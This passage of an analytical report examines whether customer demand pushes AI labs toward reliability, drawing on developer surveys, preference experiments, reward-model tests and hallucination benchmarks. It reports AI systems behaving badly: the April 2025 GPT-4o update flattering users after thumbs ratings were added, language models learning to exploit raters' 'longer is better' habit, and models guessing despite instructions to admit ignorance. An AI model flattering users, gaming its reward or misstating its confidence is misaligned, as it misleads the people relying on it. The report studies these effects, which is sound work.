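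Stack Overflow also has a stake in the result. It licenses its archive to AI developers, and in the same post it complains that chatbots use the site's answers without always crediting the people who wrote them. Its respondents probably care more than most people about where an answer came from. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they are volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

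The post also hints at how often developers act on this wish. When asked how their visits to the site had changed, 16% said they now came more often to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 52%, since developers can also check an answer in official documentation or by running the code, but it is a reminder that following sources takes more effort than saying they matter.

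We can't safely assume that these findings apply to other professions. A programmer can often test an answer in seconds, while a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a suggestion was right, and a lawyer who files a false citation risks court sanctions. Doctors and lawyers could want sources much more than developers do, but a survey of developers can't establish that.

### Accuracy against price and speed

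Few surveys make people rank accuracy against the other things they want. AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026) reports that accuracy has become the feature buyers want most in an AI tool, ahead of privacy, output quality and speed. This is weak evidence, because AlphaSense sells AI research tools to financial firms and its respondents are leaders already engaged with AI. The categories also overlap, since output quality depends partly on accuracy. And the runners-up AlphaSense names don't include price, the obvious rival to accuracy.

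For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied people with less of a commercial stake in the findings. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that build agents and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which described agents already in use or in a pilot. They conclude that reliability is the top challenge in developing agents. The survey evidence for this comes from an optional question in which respondents ranked five categories by importance for development and deployment. "Core Technical Performance" was ranked first by 38%, "Compliance and User Trust" by 17%, and "Transparency and Governance" by 3%.

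Only 29 people with deployed agents answered it, though, so the 38% represents 11 people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. The top category also covers scalability, response time and limits on computing resources as well as robustness and reliability, so some of the 11 may have been thinking of slow response times. By subtraction, 12 people put one of the two remaining categories first (data and model integrity, or system integration and validation), and both include problems that others might call unreliability.

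The interviews support the conclusion better than the ranking does. Teams described errors that multiplied as tasks grew more complex, and test sets so incomplete that they had to rely on experts instead. To cope, some let an agent read live systems but not change them, or required a person to approve critical steps. Pan and colleagues call this a deliberate trade of capability for control. It is stronger evidence than a survey answer because these teams accepted less capable agents in practice.

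Many teams also didn't need fast responses. Two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, so their builders could use slower methods that check an answer before returning it. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, mostly from frontier labs, and the teams said that running costs were negligible compared with the wages of the nurses or engineers whose time the agent saved. They tried the strongest models they could get and chose by results on their own tasks. This shows that they were willing to pay for better results, but not whether they wanted a model that makes fewer errors or one that can do more.

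For these builders, reliability also means that a model keeps behaving as it did last month, which the three wishes leave out. One team kept an old model running beside its replacement because the new one broke parts of the team's agent. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, also lists instability after model updates among six main challenges, along with unreliable signals for judging whether an agent works. A lab could meet the demand for stability by keeping old versions available longer, without reducing hallucinations.

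None of these results shows how much buyers would pay for fewer errors. Researchers could measure this by asking a firm to choose between two contracts, say $20 per user a month for a model that gets five answers in 100 wrong and $30 for one that gets two wrong. A firm that picks the second values three fewer errors per 100 answers at $10 or more per user a month, and researchers could vary the prices to find where it switches. The choices would still be hypothetical. Trials in which people choose between real model answers avoid that weakness, although participants rarely pay for what they choose.

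### Does anyone ask for calibration?

Nobody in these results asks for calibration by name, but respondents mostly chose from fixed options, which covered accuracy, trust, sources and cost. The closest category in the ranking by Pan and colleagues is "Transparency and Governance", which includes making an agent's decisions explainable, and one respondent in 29 put it first. But explaining a decision is different from estimating the probability that it is right, and a team could want honest uncertainty because it makes an agent more robust, and so choose a different category. The ranking therefore can't settle whether buyers want calibration.

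Calibration is also an odd thing for an individual to request, because a user sees one answer at a time, and a single confident mistake doesn't prove bad calibration. Detecting bad calibration requires recording many answers and checking which were correct, which a company is more likely to do than an individual.

In their interviews, Pan and colleagues found teams that use a second language model to judge each answer and give it a confidence score. Human experts review the answers with low scores, and the team checks a random sample of those with high scores. One of these teams builds an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals. Such a team needs scores that separate good answers from bad ones, and its random checks come close to a calibration test because they show how often confident answers are wrong. These teams are in effect demanding calibration, and they built the confidence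 signal themselves.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams get reliability mainly by designing the whole system, including its limits, tests and human approvals, rather than by changing the model. A customer that solves a problem this way has less reason to bring it to the lab. The complaints that still reach the lab could be about price or missing abilities, so the lab may underestimate how much work its customers put into catching errors.

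### Reliability in order to automate

The people in these surveys mostly want AI to make work more efficient, and they rarely want reliability so that they can supervise AI better. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of the 66 people who explained why they had built their agents cited higher productivity, 72% cited fewer hours of human work, and only 12% cited reducing risk. In the McKinsey survey, about 80% of both high performers and other respondents said their organisations pursued efficiency through AI, and 39% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year.

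For now, the same builders supervise their agents closely. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the 31 respondents who described their checks relied on human review. The researchers think human oversight may remain as a deliberate design choice, because experts know things that agents don't. But the interviewed teams attributed many of their limits to the agents' unreliability. A team that stops an agent after ten steps because it tends to make mistakes after that has a reason to allow more steps when the model improves, whereas a hospital that wants a nurse to make the final decision would still require one.

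Developers' answers are consistent with both outcomes. The 48% who trust what they can easily verify may want output they can read, or output that automatic tests can check while they do something else. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 67% used AI to write code in areas they already knew, where they could judge its output, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. If that share rises as models improve, demand for reliability will have helped move AI into work where mistakes reach customers directly.

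The study of software-engineering agents includes "comprehension debt" among its six challenges. This debt builds up when code accumulates faster than people come to understand it. Survey respondents broadly agreed that the six challenges were real and supported most of the study's proposed remedies, but they were less convinced by those for comprehension debt.

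## Experiments on choice: what users reward when they compare answers

More than half of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey said cited sources were very important, but they gave up nothing by saying so. Researchers get closer to real behaviour by showing people answers and recording which ones they prefer, believe or would act on. The results matter directly to labs, which train their models on the same kind of judgments.

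### Votes for citations

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where visitors typed a question, read two answers with citations, each from an unnamed model that could search the web, and voted for one. In seven weeks of spring 2025, the site drew 11,650 users from 136 countries and collected 12,652 votes.

The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts the odds of a win from the difference in strength. They added features of the answers to see which were associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for number of citations. If two answers were otherwise equal, one that was longer by one unit on the researchers' normalised scale would win about 58% of votes. An answer with the same lead in citations would win about 55%.

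To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into separate claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. If these relationships are causal, a lab could gain almost as many votes by adding irrelevant citations as by adding supporting ones.

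The citations themselves may not have won the votes, because nobody varied them on purpose. An answer with many citations, whether supporting or irrelevant, also makes many claims, and voters may have liked getting more information. But if voters had often opened the links and cared what they found, we would expect irrelevant citations to do clearly worse than supporting ones. When three experts judged a sample of 100 comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random voting would have given 50%, so the votes weren't just noise.

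### What readers can tell from an answer

People can reward accuracy only if they can detect it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025), tested whether people can tell when a model's answer is right. The 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores computed from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or word fragment). Participants never saw those scores.

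The table below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

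So the models had usable information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations included little of it. All three models are long out of date. Newer ones make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be no easier to spot.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so somebody used to a chatbot that is usually right would start with too high an estimate. But that doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

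In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Readers had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in a bare statement of about nine words. Yet the longer text didn't make them better at picking out the right answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

Wording also affected readers' confidence, which was lower when answers included "I am not sure." When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate, though that alone doesn't show that people would make better decisions.

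Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Raters in that position can't do much to reward accuracy, even if they sincerely want it.

### Hedges and refusals

People might reject a model's answer because it admits doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for signs of this in four preference datasets, which pair a text that somebody chose with one they rejected. Hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to those with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain".

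The bias is small, and if models hedge more when they know less, raters may have rejected some hedged texts for being poor rather than for being hedged. But a preference for plain statements still favours confidence, because readers take plain statements as confident. In another part of the study, 25 people saw only the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

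Users also seem to give a model little credit for abstaining. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived hallucinations as more confident than refusals. They also rated definite answers as about equally confident whether or not the system sometimes refused, so they didn't appear to infer, as a careful buyer might, that a system which declines some questions is surer of the ones it answers.

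Other experiments give mixed results on whether hedging hurts a product. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes one by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which first-person hedges in search answers made users' own answers more accurate but made users less willing to act on what the model told them. That helps users but is awkward for the company selling the model. By contrast, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction than overconfident wording did. The placement of hedges probably matters. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging only an AI's wrong moves didn't significantly reduce people's acceptance of its right moves.

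### Agreement

People also reward a model for taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who got the approving model rated its answers 0.46 points higher and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again, increases of 9% and 13%. They were also about one point more convinced that they had been in the right.

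These numbers measure what people said they would do, and nobody tracked whether they came back. According to the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one model in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Since the second model disapproved whatever the person had done, some participants who marked it down may have been right to.

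The other two experiments are less affected by this problem. In them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong. Without knowing the verdict, they rated replies that contradicted it higher than replies that agreed with it. The community could be mistaken, but its verdict gives reasonable grounds to think the lower-rated replies were better.

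A quarrel with a relative is very different from a lease dispute, where a lawyer whose model agrees with a misreading of the lease may lose the case and discover the mistake. The way participants described the models carries over more easily. According to the preprint, they called the approving model things like "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, so people can sincerely ask for an honest tool and be satisfied with one that only seems honest.

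### From votes to the next model

Votes affect a model through a chain of training steps. *The Polite Liar* (2025) divides RLHF, the standard method, into three stages. The lab first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then collects human preferences between pairs of answers and uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The lab adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices, usually with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Miroyan and colleagues used:

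P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. No person needs to vote at this stage because the reward model extrapolates from the earlier votes, including any errors in them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of raters who are tired or unable to judge the content and so fall back on the rule "longer is better". The reward model learns this rule, and the language model learns to exploit it.

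The last stage can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a plain answer to the same answer with a hedge. Under the formula, the plain answer then scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher. Labs commonly train the language model to maximise its score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If the penalty has weight β, ideal training multiplies the odds of a plain answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold, so a model that hedged half the time before this stage would hedge 12% of the time after it.

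By the same arithmetic, training would make answers more accurate if raters could recognise accuracy. If 60% of them preferred a true answer to a false one, and the reward model learned to distinguish them, training would multiply the odds of the true answer by almost 58. The outcome therefore depends on which qualities raters can recognise, and readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues recognised length and confident wording much better than truth.

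Tests suggest that some reward models have learned to penalize hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening phrase of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average and hedged ones −1.86. Taken literally, that gap implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than raters showed in the training data. But the phrases were only fragments of answers, so the reward model may have been scoring text unlike its training data.

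*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on five reward models, including the same older model. Each model scored the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure". All five gave a wrong answer a significantly higher score when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the right answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Poor content can't explain the penalty, since the answers were otherwise the same.

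Developers can at least partly fix such biases. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, removed it, and significantly reduced the bias. But fixes can go too far. The developers of several newer reward models chose training data to prevent a bias towards long answers, and those models now sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long right one. All five reward models are public, and those that frontier labs use internally may behave differently.

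### The GPT-4o update

User ratings can affect a product used by the public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

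The weight given to thumbs ratings can determine which answer wins. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65 with the same scores.

OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment was that the new signal, combined with several other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' opinions counted again when the company decided whether to release the update. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway.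 It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The episode is better evidence than most experiments because it involved a real release and the company admitted its mistake. But OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal, so we can't say how much of the damage it caused. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

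Quick ratings of single answers had helped push the model toward flattery, but after a few days of wider use, user feedback was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. This supports the claim that demand disciplines labs, but millions of people can notice flattery at once, and a wrong figure deep in a summary of forty contracts would not have caused the same outcry.

OpenAI also said in its account that it had until then used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block a launch. It promised to treat hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to hold back a release, even when user tests look good. If it keeps that promise, it will sometimes have to hold back models that users appear to prefer, because those models lack the reliability users say they want.

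### Experts, feedback and stakes

Most participants in these experiments were casual users who judged an answer or a short conversation. A law firm can have specialists read the answers and count the errors over months, so its preferences might be quite different.

Experts seem to reward citations differently. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a site where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. They collected more than 20,000 votes, and 102 researchers took part in the first phase. The site gave both competing models the same retrieved papers and removed visual formatting that might sway voters.

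Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the researchers' comparisons, adjusting for the length and content of the answers. A lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar lead in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. On Search Arena, answers with more citations had won more often. Hou and colleagues found the same pattern as in their reanalysis in a second set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, who also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. These effects are small, and they aren't strictly comparable with those in *Search Arena*, which used different statistical adjustments.

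*OmniScientist* (2025) reports a counterexample, in which the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on votes for literature reviews, especially when one answer had far more than the other. This may be a reasonable preference, since a review with only five references doesn't adequately survey the literature. An expert who wants broad coverage in a review but a few well-chosen sources elsewhere would produce both results.

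Repeated use with feedback also helps. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of a game with an AI called Marvin. Each round showed a question about a capital city and Marvin's answer, worded with confidence or doubt. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got zero if they chose to look it up. They saw the result of their decision after each round. When all the confident answers were right and all the doubtful ones were wrong, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and nearly 1% of the doubtful ones.

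Other groups used a version of Marvin that was badly calibrated at first. In one group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was perfectly calibrated for the remaining 30. Players in this group made the correct decision in only 86% of the calibrated rounds. A group that had instead seen five right answers expressed with doubt recovered to 98%. If customers react the same way, early overconfidence hurts a supplier more than early caution, and some of the harm remains after the model improves.

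Conditions in the game were much more favorable than in an office. Players got feedback in every round and played for points, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. The game also measured how people use one system, so it doesn't show which system they would buy. A hospital or bank that keeps good records could reproduce some of these conditions, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did choose models by results on their own tasks. But a proper test of the reply made on firms' behalf would have firms pay for competing models and count the errors for months, and none of these experiments did that.

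In the situations these experiments cover, people get better at relying on the right answers when the model's wording is a fair guide to whether an answer is right and they soon learn which answers were wrong. The researchers who voted on SciArena were less impressed by the number of citations than the public was, though that doesn't prove they picked the more accurate answers. Labs that want to train on expert preferences have to pay for them, which gives labs a reason to use a language model as the judge instead. The best automated judge that Zhao and colleagues tested agreed with the researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time. When Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to Skywork, a reward model trained to judge answers, a one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations cut an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points, nearly four times the effect among the human experts.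 Skywork had no access to the cited papers, so it couldn't have checked whether any of them supported the claims.

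## Benchmark records: whether released models have become less prone to guess

Each lab decides which model to release, whatever raters reward, and outsiders can then test how often that model guesses. The most useful public record comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings for people choosing between them. Since it began testing for guesses in November 2025, the leading models' wrong answers have fallen sharply, largely because the models know more. Google's models have also become much less likely to guess when they don't know the answer. OpenAI's have improved in this way only recently, and Anthropic's, which come from a company that says most of its revenue is from businesses, have not.

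### How the test works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in law, business, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An example in the grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. The model has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions tell it that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that guesses here is going against an explicit request. A second model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted, and three figures follow:

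accuracy = right ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it is easy to misread. In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% at its "high" effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got 39 right and about 49 wrong (81% of the other 61), so a little over half of its answers were false, far less than 81%. Claude Opus 4.1 had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, the highest of the 36 models tested. It must have got about 31 questions in 100 wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 49%. Per 100 questions, it gave slightly fewer correct answers than GPT-5 but about 18 fewer false ones.

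A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining the rest. At one point in 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had measured was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the net score has a similar weakness, since a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

The choice of questions also affects comparisons over time. The researchers used GPT-5 to write the questions, which may favour models from the same family, and they removed questions that were too easy for the models of 2025. Because the remaining questions were selected partly for being hard for those models, but not for later ones, some of the later gains in accuracy probably come from this selection.

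### The figures for autumn 2026

OpenAI's two newest models still guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' October 2026 article on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 50% at maximum effort and Carbon 11% at high effort. The company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same figure for Carbon and lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4% at high effort, the lowest rate of any model on the page.

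The published scores are enough to work out roughly what three of the leading models do with 100 questions:

| Model (effort) | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Carbon gives about seven fewer right answers than Opus 5.5 and about 13 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice on these questions for anyone if a wrong answer does at least 0.53 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That would include the lawyer with the lease dispute and most people who have to sign a document. Argon is even more cautious, but its net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so its accuracy must be below 50%.

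Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, ranks first for accuracy and leads Artificial Analysis' overall ranking with 65 points, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Neither result establishes its hallucination rate. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had the highest accuracy of its time but also one of the higher hallucination rates among leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second for accuracy. If it beat Fable 5.1's 68%, it gets at most 19 questions in 100 wrong, about the same as Opus 5.5, even though it guesses more often when it doesn't know.

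### A year of releases

The next table follows each lab's models over about a year. "Version" refers to the set of test questions, which Artificial Analysis changed in October 2026.

| Lab | Model | Effort | Version | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | high | 1 | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 1 | 92% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | max | 1 | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 1.1 | 59% |
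| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | not stated | 1 | about 49% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | not stated | 1 | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 1 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 1.1 | 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | not stated | 1 | 91% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 1.1 | 11% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | not stated | 1 | 64% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | reasoning | 1 | 17% |

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, though the median change was only 0.6. Individual models' hallucination rates may have changed more. Fable 5.1's, for example, fell from 73% on the old set to roughly 69% on the new one. The change in questions could therefore explain some or all of the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 51% to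 GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

Figures can change even without a new version. The Decoder reported a rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but by September Artificial Analysis gave 63.6% for a model of the same name. Anthropic's safeguards may have contributed. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with a mechanism that passes messages flagged as risky to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in about 8% of tasks across its tests. Some answers credited to Fable 5 therefore came from Opus 4.8, and the share could change whenever Anthropic adjusted its filters. Gaps of less than about ten points between rows of the table deserve little weight.

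Google's drop is far too large for such effects to explain. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* described a model that almost always guessed when it lacked the answer, and Google's next generation of models rarely does. Gemini 3 Flash was a fast, cheap model, so the comparison isn't like for like, but the change is still large. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the rate of such guessing fell from 64% to 17% by spring 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 as having the lowest rate.

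OpenAI's rate was higher in summer 2026 than a year earlier. The rate fell in a single step, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that accuracy also rose by 4 points. Both models answered the old questions at maximum effort, so this is one of the cleanest comparisons in the record.

Anthropic's models became more prone to guess for part of the year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes Opus 5's hallucination rate of 50% to its answering more often when unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% against 63.6%. Those rates work out to 23.8 wrong answers per 100 questions for Fable 5.1 and 22.0 for Fable 5. The new model therefore gave 1.8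 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score did not change. For a customer who loses more from a false answer than they gain from a true one, Fable 5.1 was slightly worse on this test.

### Do labs that sell to businesses guess less?

If business demand makes models more cautious, the labs that depend most on business customers should have the lowest hallucination rates. Daniela Amodei's remarks about Anthropic's revenue suggest that it depends on them most among the large labs, so its rates should be the lowest. OpenAI also sells to companies but has an enormous consumer business in ChatGPT, and Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising.

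The prediction was fairly accurate at first. In Jackson and colleagues' November 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed much less than GPT-5, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of only 26%. Opus 4.1 also had the best net scores in law and software engineering, two fields with many paying customers. A year later the prediction fails, because Google is far ahead and Anthropic's models are in the same range as OpenAI's or worse. Anthropic depended on business customers throughout, so its customer base can't easily explain why its rate stopped being unusually low.

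With only three labs, though, Anthropic would have come out best by chance one time in three, so neither the early success nor the later failure proves much. Cohere, a smaller Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, fits the prediction better. Its Command A+ model had the third-lowest rate on the autumn results page, at 14%.

The questions may also be a poor match for the work businesses buy models to do. An office usually gives a model its own documents and asks about them, while AA-Omniscience tests memory. A separate benchmark from the company Vectara checks whether a model's summary of a supplied text adds anything the text doesn't support. According to a comparison by CodingFleet, a website about coding tools, the error rate on Vectara's benchmark is 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 had the second-best net score on AA-Omniscience among the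 models compared. The source is weak, but it suggests that a lab can do well at one kind of honesty and less well at another. It doesn't support the prediction either, since Anthropic trails OpenAI on Vectara's test.

Another possibility is that business demand is real but doesn't favour caution. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) distinguished between facts, which a model should never make up, and work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. Kahn attributed much of Claude's success with businesses to its coding skill. A programmer with good automatic tests loses little from a failed attempt, so a lab that listens closely to programmers might train its models to try more often, and the models could then guess more on factual questions too. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, Anthropic's rates reflect what its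 customers want, with programmers' preference for attempts outweighing lawyers' preference for caution.

### How much the main ranking rewards caution

Many buyers will see only a model's overall rank. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Tests in which the model works with tools, including coding, office projects and scientific research, make up 70%.

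At these weights, a model that cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 11% without losing accuracy would gain 2.4 points (48 × 0.05). It could gain as much by scoring 16 points higher on FrontierCode, a coding test that counts for 15% of the index. A lab that wants to rank higher therefore has much more to gain from better coding and research agents, which can earn up to 70 points, than from caution, which can earn at most 5.

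The small weight can still change the order near the top. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. If Carbon had guessed as often as Opus 5.5 and its accuracy had stayed the same, it would have lost almost 2 points and fallen below Opus 5.5.

The index also penalises guessing more heavily than its weights suggest. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on the other 20, which gives it a hallucination rate of 50%. If it then answers ten of the questions it used to skip and gets five right, its accuracy rises to 65%, which adds 0.5 points to its index score. But it now has 25 wrong answers among the 35 questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate rises to 71%, which subtracts about 1.1 points. Its index score therefore falls, even though its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is still 40.

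In general, one more guess raises the index score only if its chance p of being right satisfies

p > 1 / (2(1 − c) + 1 − h)

where c is the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions. The threshold is 77% for the model in the example and about 83% for one like Claude Opus 5.5. It is so high because a right guess also removes a question from the group over which the rate is calculated, so the existing wrong answers make up a larger share of what is left.

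This makes the index quite different from the accuracy-only leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues criticised. A lab that tuned its model purely for this index would train it to decline to answer unless its confidence was fairly high, though the lab might not bother for so few points. The leading labs' models guess far more than such a model would, which suggests that the labs didn't tune them for this part of the index, or that the models can't estimate their chances of being right well enough to benefit.

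Some specialist tests are stricter. Artificial Analysis built the latest version of its legal test with Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. The test checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is a fairly direct example of a business customer changing how people measure models, but the test doesn't count towards the overall index.

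### What OpenAI reports about its own models

AA-Omniscience uses deliberately hard questions, so it can't show how often ordinary users meet a false statement. OpenAI's own figures come closer. The company publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another model with web access look for factual errors in the answers. Aigazine, a trade publication, gives these results for the versions that reason before answering:

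| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

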